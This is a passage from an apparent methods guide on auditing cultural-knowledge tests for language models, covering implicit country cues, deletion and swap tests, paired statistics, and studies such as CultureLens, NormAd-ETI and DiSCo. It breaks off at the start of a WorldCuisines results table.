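| Two implicit cues | The conversation up to the second cue | Almost always |
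| Full implicit | The whole conversation, with both cues | Almost always |
| Full explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from [country]" | Always |

For a recent model, an item that mentions two local details but not the country's name is therefore nearly the same as one that names the country. The 80 percent figure is a reason to expect high grades for the cues in a particular test, but it can't replace grading them, because it is an average over ten countries and many kinds of cue.

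In a separate task, the models answered the user's question about the image, and the researchers checked only the unit. For example, a user in France should get an answer in Celsius or euros. Without any cue, models chose a suitable unit 30 to 60 percent of the time. As cues were added, this share rose much more slowly than the share of countries they named correctly. With two cues, they almost always identified the user's country but still often gave the wrong unit. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama.

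Units don't test adaptation very well, because eight of the ten countries use the metric system for everything. Prices are a better test, since each country has its own currency. Human annotators who had lived in the relevant country chose a suitable unit in 91 percent of the conversations they checked, but in only 77 percent of the Brazilian ones, where the researchers suspect confusion with Spanish or Portuguese cultures.

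#### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Models chose the right unit more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They improved further when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first and answer accordingly. With this prompt, the best reasoning models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country.

The researchers also searched the written reasoning for an explicit link between country and unit, such as "the user is from China, so maybe the unit should be in km/h". Under guided reasoning, they found one in 97 percent of responses from the larger Qwen model, 71 percent from the smaller one, and only 3 percent from the smallest Gemma model. These figures are probably too low, because the search missed links made without a connecting word such as "so".

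A high grade shows what a model can infer from a cue when asked, but the model may not make that inference while answering the item. Whether it does can depend on the reasoning setting, so the auditor should use the same setting to grade the cues and run the test.

#### What models assume without a cue

The null conversations show that a model's default culture can change with the question, so an auditor can't measure it once and apply the result to every topic. When the researchers asked where the user was from, the most common reply was that this was unknown, and the country named most often was the United States. The larger Qwen model named it 94 percent of the time, while the smaller one declined to answer. The same models favored metric units, which Americans don't use for most everyday measurements. For prices they favored dollars, which Gemini used in 100 percent of cases.

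### How much a personal name reveals

Names are the most common implicit cue in the maths problems, and a natural choice for a writer who wants to avoid stating the country. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1-mini could match each of 7,534 full names to one of 99 nationalities. With ordinary prompts, the model was right for 71 to 78 percent of the names.

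Inoshita raised accuracy to 82 percent with a less direct method, which was to ask the model to recall famous people with the same or a similar name and take the most common nationality among them. Accuracy was 86 percent with 14 regions in place of nationalities, and 91 percent with six continents.

These figures probably overstate how strong a cue a name is in a typical test item. Some of the names belong to famous people, such as Natalie Cook, an Australian Olympic champion in beach volleyball, so the model may have recalled facts about the person. Test items also tend to use only a first name. On the other hand, the most frequent errors, calling a Tamil person Indian and an English or Welsh person British, hardly count as errors.

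In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) used only first names, 900 of them from 30 countries. They told models "My name is [name]", then asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. Another model judged whether each response leaned towards a particular culture, and its judgments matched human labels 95 percent of the time. The researchers then subtracted the result for the same questions asked without a name.

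Korean, Russian and Indian names had strong effects. In Llama, a Korean or Russian name raised the share of responses that leaned towards that country by roughly 40 to 50 points. Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names had little effect, and in some models they made suggestions from those countries rarer than with no name. Effects also varied widely among names from the same country, and a small number of names accounted for much of the total. An auditor who grades "Min-jun" therefore can't assume that another Korean name would get the same grade.

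A name had a stronger effect when the question also contained the word "tradition", which had very little effect without a name. Many cultural items contain this word, so it is better to grade a name inside its item than on its own.

#### Why a name is an unreliable label

Many names belong to several countries. The table shows how often responses leaned towards different countries for some of the names Pawar and colleagues studied.

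| Name | Countries that responses leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Juan | Mexico 13.9%, United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| James | United States 12.2%, United Kingdom 5.5%, Ireland 3.4%, Canada 0.6% |
| Yu | Japan 15.2%, China 13.7% |
| Maryam | Iran 6.6%, Morocco 2.0% |

If an item about a Canadian custom relies on "James" to indicate Canada, a model will probably think of the United States.

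Even a name strongly associated with one country is weak evidence of where its owner grew up. People migrate, marry across cultures and name children after grandparents, and some immigrants adopt names that are common in their new country. In one of Inoshita's examples, the model, when asked directly, mistook Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, for an Indian. If a test item were about what he ate at school, his name would suggest the wrong country.

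A name can thus be a strong hint without determining the answer. A boy called "Min-jun" could live in Los Angeles and get pancakes on his birthday, but "Busan" makes seaweed soup the better answer. The inventory therefore needs another column beside the grade, where someone who knows the culture records whether the cue settles the answer. If a name is an item's only cue, it often won't settle the answer, even if every model guesses the intended country.

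#### Different cues for the same group

Replacing one cue with another of the same meaning can change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) showed this for race and gender in the United States, using 14.8 million requests to three models for advice on health, pay and the law. The requests indicated that a user was Black, for example, through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement.

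They measured how each cue changed a model's answers and compared the changes across requests. Names and direct statements for the same racial group had similar effects (a correlation of about 0.84), but the correlation between dialect and the other cues was only about 0.49. Black and White versions of the same type of cue had a correlation of 0.98, so the type of cue mattered more than the group. In 32 percent of cases, a researcher who used only one type of cue would have reached the opposite conclusion about which race a model favoured to the one most other types supported. For gender the figure was 23 percent.

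Tonneau and colleagues also graded the cues by asking the models to infer the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 percent of the time from a direct statement, 10 percent from dialect, and 9 to 36 percent from a name, depending on the list of names. Names were much weaker cues here than those in CAPRI, presumably because telling apart two groups in one country is harder than telling France from China.

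This way of grading can underestimate a cue's influence. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger differences in its answers than in any other model's, perhaps because dialect also changes the grammar and reading level of the request. CAPRI also found that Gemini reacted to added conversation in much the same way wherever the user came from. When the researchers asked it what time of day a clock showed, adding the first cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

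These studies didn't use cultural knowledge tests, and race in the United States may be a special case. Still, it is prudent to test an important item with several cues for the same country, such as two names and a city, and to report the result for each cue separately.

### Guessing a country that has been masked

To find out how much a whole item reveals, rather than a single cue, an auditor can hide the country's name and ask a model to restore it. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) did this with 700 statements about five countries. One was "Ayurveda is a traditional ___ system of medicine", where the answer is "Indian".

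| Country | GPT-4, English statements | GPT-4, statements in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| India | 90% | 94% |
| China | 80% | 79% |
| United States | 70% | Not applicable |
| Iran | 62% | 67% |
| Kenya | 45% | 61% |

The local languages were Hindi, Chinese, Farsi and Swahili. Deleting "Indian" from statements like the one about Ayurveda would remove very little information, because the model can restore the word nine times in ten.

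The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Some statements were much vaguer than others, such as "___ spend a lot of money on clothes every year", where the expected answer was "Americans". Shen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing countries directly. In another statement, the expected answer for who celebrates Nowruz was "Iranians", although Kurds, Afghans and Tajiks celebrate it too. A wrong guess may mean that the model doesn't know the custom or that the custom isn't unique to one country.

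A correct guess can also be misleading. The researchers gave the models statements that are true everywhere, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", and asked which of the five countries each statement most likely described. Together, the models chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. So a model may restore "Americans" to a vague sentence just because that is its default answer.

The effect of stating the country also varies by country, so grades from one country's items don't apply to another's. In *CulTrace*, the correct culture appeared in 53 percent of the readings from Llama's layers for Spain but only 7 percent for Algeria.

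### Marking by people or by a model

A large test may contain thousands of cues, so researchers may want to use a model to find them. Karim and colleagues gave GPT-4o seven worked examples and had it mark the cultural entities in test questions. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 130 questions. One judged that GPT-4o had marked every entity correctly in 73.8 percent of them, and the other put the figure at 79.2 percent. When prompted to check its own work, GPT-4o rated only 66.2 percent as correct.

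A single missing or mislabelled entity made the whole question wrong, so accuracy per cue was probably higher than these figures suggest. For example, a model that marks each cue correctly 92 percent of the time will get all the cues right in about 78 percent of questions with three cues. This strict standard is still the right one for an audit, because one remaining cue can be enough to identify the country. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but an auditor should confirm this on a sample.

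Some errors were inconsistent labels, such as "name" in one question and "Person name" in another. Others were cues that GPT-4o had missed or assigned to the wrong type. The team revised the prompt, ran it again on all the questions, had GPT-4o look for the known kinds of error, and then inspected the whole set themselves. They found human inspection most important for regional family terms, local foods and place names.

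Local knowledge also helps find cues that nobody thought to list. Some CAPRI annotators gave room sizes in *jō*, a Japanese unit, or *pyeong*, a Korean one, neither of which was on the researchers' list of accepted answers. It makes sense to have a model make the first pass and then have a person from the culture review every item. A second reader from elsewhere may notice cues that a local misses because the wording seems ordinary.

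### Cues that are easy to miss

Word choice is probably the easiest cue to overlook, because a word can hint at a place without being a name or a local object. The word "flat" points away from the United States, and so does the spelling "colour". CAPRI uses images partly to avoid such cues, and cites earlier work showing that a writer's choice among English synonyms can reveal their native language.

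The language of the question is also a cue, and it is easy to miss because it is everywhere in the item. In a small experiment, CAPRI translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. A Qwen model could easily tell that the user was from South Korea, France or Brazil, even from the final question alone, but it still gave the price in dollars in 29 percent of those cases. Some languages narrow the choice of country more than others. Korean leaves few candidates, while Spanish leaves about twenty, so the language should be graded in the inventory like any other cue.

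Formats and units are also easy to miss, because a date such as 15/09/1952 or a supply voltage of 120 V looks like plain data. Even one cue left in a test matters, since Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word sharply reduced the explicit–implicit gap.

To check for missed cues, the auditor replaces every cue in the inventory with neutral wording and asks a model again to name the country. If the model still answers "South Korea" much more often than it does for unrelated neutral items, the inventory is missing a cue. CAPRI's neutral conversations passed this kind of check, but they were about thermometers and chairs, which aren't tied to a country. An item about the Dragon Boat Festival will fail however carefully the auditor works, because the festival is both the subject of the question and a cue to China.

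## Deleting the cue and reading the drop in accuracy

Once the inventory is finished, an auditor can measure how much a model's score depends on the cues. The model answers every item twice, once as written and once without the cue, and the auditor compares the results item by item. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model did better with the cue, but not why. One common reason has little to do with the model: some questions no longer have a correct answer without the cue.

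### Writing the second version

The two versions should differ only in the cue. If the editor also shortens the question or reorders the options, the difference in accuracy will partly reflect those changes.

Researchers often have a language model do the rewriting. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives a prompt for restating the same question in correct grammar without mentioning the country or region. Such a prompt removes explicit cues but can leave implicit ones. Khanuja and colleagues used a similar prompt, and in one of their worked examples the rewrite drops "in Canada" from a sentence but keeps the mention of maple syrup. For a deletion test, the editor should therefore work through the inventory cue by cue, then check whether a model can still name the country.

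Models also change some answers by chance. Running the original version twice shows how many answers change when the wording stays the same.

### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a model answers 200 items in both versions, with these invented results:

| | Right without the cue | Wrong without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the cue** | 100 | 50 |
| **Wrong with the cue** | 10 | 40 |

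Of the 200 items, the model gets 150 right with the cue (75 percent) and 110 without it (55 percent), a drop of 20 points. The drop comes entirely from the 60 items on which the two results differ. The model gets 50 of these right only with the cue and 10 only without it, so the drop is (50 − 10) / 200 = 0.20.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain a split as uneven as 50 to 10. If the cue made no difference, an item whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number of items the model gets right only with the cue and $c$ the number it gets right only without it. The version of the formula in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes a small correction for working with whole numbers:

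$$
\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-1)^2}{60} = 25.35
$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce a value as high as 25.35 less than once in a million tests. If only a few items change, an exact calculation of the coin-toss probability is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses one to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. For 60 tosses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 10 is about one in six million.

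The test says that the drop is unlikely to be chance, but not how precisely 200 items measure it. For that, the auditor needs the standard error of the difference:

$$
SE = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{60-8}}{200} \approx 0.036
$$

This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 27 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would widen it to 11 to 29 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why pairing helps when two models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, so comparing results question by question removes part of the variation. Across the 40 pairs of models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the unpaired formula typically required about twice as many questions as the paired test. That matters for cultural tests, which may have only a few dozen items per country.

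### Why the cue made a difference

On the 50 items that the model got right only with the cue, it may have guessed by loose association, or recalled a fact that it uses only when something points to the country. Or deleting the cue may have left the question with more than one correct answer, in which case the auditor marked "pancakes" wrong only because the answer key was written for Korea.

A model may also decline to answer the cue-free version, as GPT-4o sometimes did in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. An auditor should count these cases separately from wrong answers.

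The 10 items that the model got right only without the cue may be due to chance. But a cue can also lower a model's score by leading it to a stereotyped answer.

Making a question clearer can also expose gaps in knowledge. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested models on vague questions about images from Korea, then on more explicit versions. Missing cultural knowledge caused 12.7 percent of errors on the vague questions and 19.0 percent of the errors that remained on the explicit ones. For example, models mistook orange sandbags, placed beside a rural road for use in snow, for safety markers or wasp traps.

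### Sorting the items

People who know the culture can identify the underdetermined items by marking, for each cue-free version, every option that would be correct in some ordinary setting. They should review all 200 items, not just the 50, without seeing the model's answers, which might influence their judgment.

A Korean annotator alone isn't enough, because someone who grew up in Korea may assume that the question is about Korea and find seaweed soup obvious. An annotator from another country should answer the same question. If an American chooses pancakes and both are right about their own countries, the question doesn't specify enough to have a single correct answer.

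*CultureScore* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, includes a similar step. After removing country names from the prompts, the researchers used a language model to filter out those that no longer suggested a particular culture, such as "a family having dinner". They kept prompts with a holiday, food or landmark that a casual observer would associate with the country. The remaining prompts therefore still contain cultural cues, which is reasonable for testing whether a video model responds to such details.

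Some items have no single correct answer even when they name the country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compared everyday customs across regions of India and found that answers matched across all the regions on only 39.4 percent of questions. An item about a custom that varies by region needs to name the region, or the auditor should leave it out of the comparison.

Suppose the annotators find that 70 of the 200 items are underdetermined without their cues:

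| Result | All items | Underdetermined | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Right only with the cue | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Right only without the cue | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Never right | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 130 |

On the remaining 130 items, accuracy falls from 71.5 to 63.1 percent, a drop of about 8.5 points instead of 20. McNemar's statistic is now 4.0, which is only just significant.

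The model could still have answered the 18 remaining items by guessing or by recalling facts. Annotators can help separate the two by marking the items that have no same-culture distractors, which are the easiest to guess from the cue. The model may also not know the answers to the 75 items it got right both with and without the cue, since models can score above chance from the answer options alone.

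### CultureLens

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without the country named on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, a collection of country profiles, and a language model turned each one into a scenario that doesn't name the country. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Indonesian profile, people there don't open gifts immediately, so the correct answer is to put it aside for later.

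The researchers varied three kinds of evidence in the scenarios: the country, a relevant value such as avoiding offence, and the norm itself. They tested six combinations of these, one condition with no evidence, and one that paired the country with a false norm, such as "people open gifts immediately". Three models answered both by choosing between two options and by writing free advice. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm, and agreed with human annotators about 86 percent of the time.

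The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the norm.

| Evidence given | Llama, two options | Gemma, two options | Qwen, two options | Llama, free answer | Gemma, free answer | Qwen, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| Norm | 85.6 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
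| Country and value | 85.4 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and norm | 93.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country, value and norm | 94.7 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The rows with a value cover only the 3,495 scenarios that have one. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, so larger models may behave differently.

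When the models chose between two options with no country named, they scored 70 to 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Naming the country added 6 to 11 points in this format and 14 to 23 points in free answers, so a multiple-choice test can make the cue look much less important. The two-option scores also overstated how well the models would answer without options to choose from. Of the scenarios a model got right with two options and the country named, its free answer matched the norm in only 65 to 81 percent.

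When the country is removed, a score of 70 percent means that the models' general assumptions about good behaviour matched the documented norm in 70 percent of cases. It does not measure knowledge about Indonesia or any other country. Some norms, such as criticising a colleague's plan tactfully, are good advice in many countries. But whether a host opens a present immediately or later depends on the country, so the birthday scenario has no single answer without one.

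The value row shows that values raised two-option scores to between 82 and 94 percent. Being told that it is important to avoid offence often makes one option look better, even though it doesn't tell a model what to do with a present. In free answers, a value alone was no better overall than the country alone on the same scenarios.

#### An English-speaking default

Without any evidence of the country, free-form answers matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also read 45 wrong answers given when no country was named, and all but one recommended a specific practice that conflicted with the local one. Typical advice was to call a colleague by first name or to fill a silence in a meeting.

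The drop in accuracy after deletion is hard to compare between countries. Removing "United States" from an item may change the score very little because the model defaults to the United States anyway. Removing "Indonesia" can lower the score substantially even if the model has learned as much about Indonesia. A small drop on American items is therefore not evidence that the model has learned more about American customs.

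The models' internal states showed a similar pattern. Arif and colleagues recorded the state at the end of each prompt, just before the model began its answer, with and without the country. They measured the size of the shift as

$$
\sigma = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{none}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{none}} \rVert}
$$

Here $h_{\text{country}}$ and $h_{\text{none}}$ are the two states, and the double bars denote a state's length when its list of numbers is treated as an arrow. A shift of 0.4 means naming the country moved the state by 40 percent of its original length.

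Naming the United States caused the smallest shift of the 75 countries in every model. Countries with larger shifts also tended to gain more in free answers, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. The correlations were somewhat weaker but still clear without the five English-speaking countries. They support the idea that a country cue matters most when it moves a model away from its default, though they don't show that the shift causes the gain.

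#### A false norm

Stating a false norm alongside the country reduced two-option scores to between 29 and 44 percent, below random guessing. Models often gave the answer that matched the false norm, even when they had answered correctly from the country alone. Llama, for instance, classified declining a second helping as polite in Sweden, but as impolite after the prompt stated the opposite norm.

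To test whether the false norm had erased the knowledge or only overridden it, the researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from using the norm's words while answering. Much of the knowledge had evidently survived. In scenarios that the models could answer from the country alone, the share of correct free answers rose from 26 to 89 percent for Llama and from 18 to 86 percent for Gemma. In the other scenarios, it rose by only 7 points for Llama and 19 for Gemma.

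In a deletion test, a false or misleading detail would increase the number of items that a model gets right only without the cue. The effect also depends on how the prompt presents the detail. Correct free answers fell to between 5 and 8 percent when the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, but adding that the user doubted it raised them to between 43 and 91 percent.

Naming the country also made models more likely to accept true norms. When no country was named, Gemma rejected the statement that people point with their chins. It accepted the statement when the setting was given as Samoa, where the norm comes from. A country name can thus affect whether a model accepts the rest of the question, as well as which facts it uses.

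Training the models on correct answers for each country improved their open-ended answers when only the country was given, but made them more likely to follow false norms. Adding training examples that corrected false norms raised the rate at which the models resisted them to 85–92 percent, but made the models somewhat less likely to accept true norms.

### Giving the location in stages

Two other tests vary how precisely the prompt states the location. Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024), in *IndoCulture*, asked people from 11 Indonesian provinces to write 2,429 items about local customs. Each item has three possible continuations of a sentence. The researchers tested models with prompts that gave no location, "Indonesia" or the province.

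*Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for 3,482 items from 13 Arab countries. Its test, ArabCulture, has three conditions: no location, a region such as the Gulf or the Levant, and both region and country.

| Test and model | No location | Broad location | Precise location |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoCulture, GPT-4 | 69.1% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
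| IndoCulture, Llama-3 Instruct 70B | 68.5% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| IndoCulture, GPT-3.5 | 59.8% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| IndoCulture, Llama-2 13B | 47.6% | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| ArabCulture, GPT-4o | 88.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| ArabCulture, Qwen2.5 Instruct 72B | 80.1% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| ArabCulture, ALLaM 7B | 67.4% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| ArabCulture, Llama-3.3 Instruct 70B | 75.4% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| ArabCulture, Jais-v3 Chat 30B | 60.1% | 56.2% | 54.0% |

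These models are now old, but IndoCulture's results are still informative. For GPT-4, naming the country added 2.7 points, and naming the province instead added another 4.1. The test's writers had based the wrong options on local culture and chosen ones that could be correct in other regions, so "Indonesia" often wouldn't have narrowed the choice. The province helped more only in the stronger models, which suggests that a model needs to know something about the provinces to benefit from the cue.

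Neither test had a condition free of cues. IndoCulture's questions are in Indonesian, so its condition without a location is closer to the implicit side of the explicit–implicit gap. One item about the province of Aceh also says that a man wore "traditional Acehnese clothing". An Egyptian item in ArabCulture asks what people add to *koshari*, a dish strongly associated with Egypt. Sadallah and colleagues acknowledge that landmarks and national events in some items give away the location. This may be one reason naming the country added only 1.5 points for GPT-4o.

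The extra location information lowered some ArabCulture scores, by 4.2 points for Llama-3.3 and 6.1 for Jais. The researchers don't establish a cause. The averages don't show how many answers changed in each direction, so a model whose score hardly moved, such as Qwen, may have gained on some items and lost on others. A paired table like the one for the 200 items would show both counts.

Both teams screened for ambiguous questions by having a second person from the same province or country answer each one, and discarded those the person got wrong. This helps explain the perfect human scores that both papers report. The screening doesn't show that the questions can be answered without a location, because the second person knew which place they were about. The reviewers also marked whether each custom was specific to the province or country, and an auditor could use these labels to look for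 questions that no longer have a single correct answer once the location is deleted.

### Questions with four right answers

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes every question ambiguous by removing the country names from BLEND questions and giving each one four options from different cultures. All four are valid answers, so a model's choice without context can't be marked wrong, but it shows the model's default culture. The benchmark's 304 questions cover 12 cultures.

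Six models chose British or American options about 35 percent of the time, adjusted for how often each culture appeared, compared with about 17 percent if they had no preference. They chose Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options 3 percent of the time each. Many of the British and American choices would have counted as errors in a deletion test.

The researchers then told the models where the user was, which made one option the target. The models chose it 43 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When also told to choose something locally appropriate and familiar, they chose it 50 to 66 percent of the time. Naming the country helps, but the models still often miss the target, even when the other options come from other cultures. Some of these misses may be reasonable, since a snack that is popular in one country can also be popular in another.

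To separate the effect of naming a culture from a model's existing preference for it, Arora and colleagues calculated what they call Signal Lift:

$$
\text{Signal Lift} = \text{target rate with location} - \text{default rate without location}
$$

If a model chooses the British option 30 percent of the time without context and 80 percent of the time with "UK", the lift is 50 points. In the study, the lift was 44 to 58 points for the United Kingdom but 25 to 37 for Northern Nigeria. The models rarely chose the Nigerian options without context, so the rate had more room to rise. The smaller lift therefore suggests that the models had learned less about Northern Nigeria or made less use of what they had learned.

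In a final condition, the prompt gave one fact about each of the four cultures but no user location. The models' choices hardly changed, which the researchers interpret as evidence of a deeply entrenched preference. The result is less striking because the facts did not indicate which culture was relevant, so a model that understood all four had no particular reason to change its choice.

### When naming the country brings no gain

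Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, found no benefit from naming the country. They gave five models 14 culturally sensitive situations and asked for a formal description of the people involved, their possible actions and the consequences. In one situation, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The hosts want men and women to sit together, but a staff member says the venue prefers to separate them.

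Each situation had an anonymised version and one that named the country. Automated checks gave the two versions almost the same scores for including relevant elements and avoiding unsupported assumptions. The largest change was a fall of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. For four of the five models, naming the country also reduced the structural match with a reference description, by as much as 0.144.

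This result is a counterexample to the idea that a country name always improves performance, but it is weak evidence about cultural quizzes. The models were building descriptions rather than recalling customs, and the tasks rewarded them for leaving uncertain norms open. A model could score well on the seating problem without knowing any fact specific to Saudi Arabia. The study also collected only one response for each combination of model, situation and version, and no human reviewed the semantic scores. Its result is consistent with the mixed results from ArabCulture, where more location information sometimes made no difference or lowered the score.

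### A drop caused by missing information

NormAd-ETI, a test of everyday etiquette, shows how easily a drop in accuracy can mislead. It has 2,615 short stories, and the model answers "Yes", "No" or "Neither" when asked whether a character's behaviour is acceptable. The prompt supplies a specific rule, a country with a general value, or only a country. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. Mean accuracy fell from 0.784 with the rule to 0.612 with the country and value, and to 0.546 with the country alone.

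Some of the drop in accuracy may come from stories whose correct answer depends on the rule, rather than from the models knowing too little about the countries. For the 797 stories labeled Neutral, the correct answer is "Neither" because the test's creators paired each story with an irrelevant rule. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly.

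When the prompt gives only a country and not the rule, the model can't tell that the rule is irrelevant. The country doesn't help either, because the story about the guest was written for Austria and the prompt names Peru, which the test's creators used to construct the Neutral version. It is sensible to answer that the guest behaved acceptably, but the test marks that answer wrong.

Accuracy on Neutral items fell from 47 percent with the rule to 5 percent with the country alone. These items make up 30 percent of the test but account for slightly more than half of the drop. Accuracy on the other items fell from 92 to 76 percent, which may well reflect missing knowledge, because the model has to supply the local rule itself.

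#### Two questions in place of one

Singh and colleagues argue that answering the original question requires deciding both whether a rule applies to the story and whether the behaviour follows it. They tested each decision with a separate question, or probe.

- **The applicability probe** asks only whether the norm is relevant to the story. The researchers removed the sentence at the end of each story that asks whether the behaviour is acceptable, since it could distract from this question.
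- **The conformity probe** asks only whether the behaviour is acceptable and allows only "Yes" or "No". It uses the 1,818 stories to which the rule does apply.

They scored both with Youden's $J$, which adds the shares of correct answers in the two classes and subtracts 1. On the conformity probe, a model that accepts 90 percent of the acceptable behaviour and rejects 80 percent of the unacceptable behaviour has a $J$ of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Random answers give a $J$ of about 0.

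| Mean of seven models | Rule shown | Country and value | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original question | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Applicability probe ($J$) | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity probe ($J$) | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

When given only a country, the models were almost at chance in judging whether the hidden rule applied, as expected, but still well above chance in judging the behaviour. This remaining ability is hard to see in the original score, especially for strong models. With the country alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 0.928 to 0.653 on the original question and got none of the Neutral items right. On the conformity probe, its $J$ fell only from 0.965 to 0.878, equivalent to a drop in average accuracy across the two classes from about 98 to 94 percent.

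The researchers also tried to repair the original question by explaining what "Neither" meant. This raised accuracy on Neutral items by 33 points when the prompt included the rule, but by only 12 when it gave just the country. Some of the improvement came from models becoming more likely to choose "Neither" in general, since a vague extra sentence with no definition also helped. Another version, with four detailed options, raised accuracy on Neutral items to 69 percent when the prompt gave only the country, but models also gave a neutral answer to 59 percent of the items whose correct answer was "Yes" or "No".

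The two probes separated the decisions well in the two strongest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, when the prompt showed the rule. But the five smaller models said that a rule didn't apply an average of 38 points more often when the behaviour broke it than when the behaviour followed it. Asking one of them, Gemma-4B, to write a short explanation first reduced this difference from 56 to 15 points. For models like these, Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the difference alongside the applicability score, because the probe still partly measures whether the model approves of the behaviour.

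## Swapping the cue for a wrong one

Deleting a cue often leaves a question vague, so accuracy may fall because of the question rather than the model. If the auditor replaces the cue instead, the question stays fluent and specific but points to another culture. Wrong answers are also more informative, because the auditor knows in advance which answer the new cue suggests.

Swap tests follow one of two designs, and each needs its own scoring. In the first, the new cue is irrelevant and the correct answer stays the same. Suppose the birthday item gains a sentence saying that Min-jun's family ate at a Mexican restaurant the night before. Seaweed soup is still the right answer, and a model that switches to chilaquiles has followed the wrong cue. Besides the fall in accuracy, the auditor can measure how far the cue pulls answers towards its own culture:

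$$
\text{pull} = P(y_{\text{cue}} \mid x + c_{\text{wrong}}) - P(y_{\text{cue}} \mid x)
$$

Here $y_{\text{cue}}$ is the answer that the wrong cue suggests, $x$ is the item and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ is the added cue. The comparison is fairer if $x$ contains a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one about dinner at a restaurant near the station, because any extra sentence can change a model's answer.

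In the second design, the new cue changes the correct answer. Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan and orange in America, so a model should change its answer when "America" replaces "Japan". Each version needs its own answer key, and a good metric is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that always gives the same answer for both countries scores zero, even if that answer is right for one of them.

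Confusing the two designs can reverse the result. Imagine 100 pairs like the pumpkin question, each with two options, and a tester who forgets to change the key:

| | Japan | America, correct key | America, Japanese key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the country | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Model that ignores the country | 90% | 10% | 90% |

If the answer key is wrong, the first model seems badly misled and the second seems perfectly robust. The opposite mistake is to require a new answer when the cue is irrelevant, which rewards models for being easy to mislead.

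Even with a correct answer key, a model can answer both versions of the question correctly by loose association if the only options are a Korean dish and a Mexican one.

### Naming a dish after a misleading hint

In *WorldCuisines*, Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2024) ran an early, large test of the first design. They asked models that accept images to name dishes in photographs, using questions in 30 languages and dialects. Some questions gave no context. Others gave a helpful location, such as asking what people in Brazil call a photographed *coxinha*, a Brazilian snack. Misleading questions mentioned an unrelated place or cuisine. In one, a user who had lunch at a Korean restaurant yesterday is about to eat the photographed dish, eggs Benedict.

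The models either chose from five names or wrote their own answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Five options: no context | Helpful | Misleading | Free answer: no context | Helpful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
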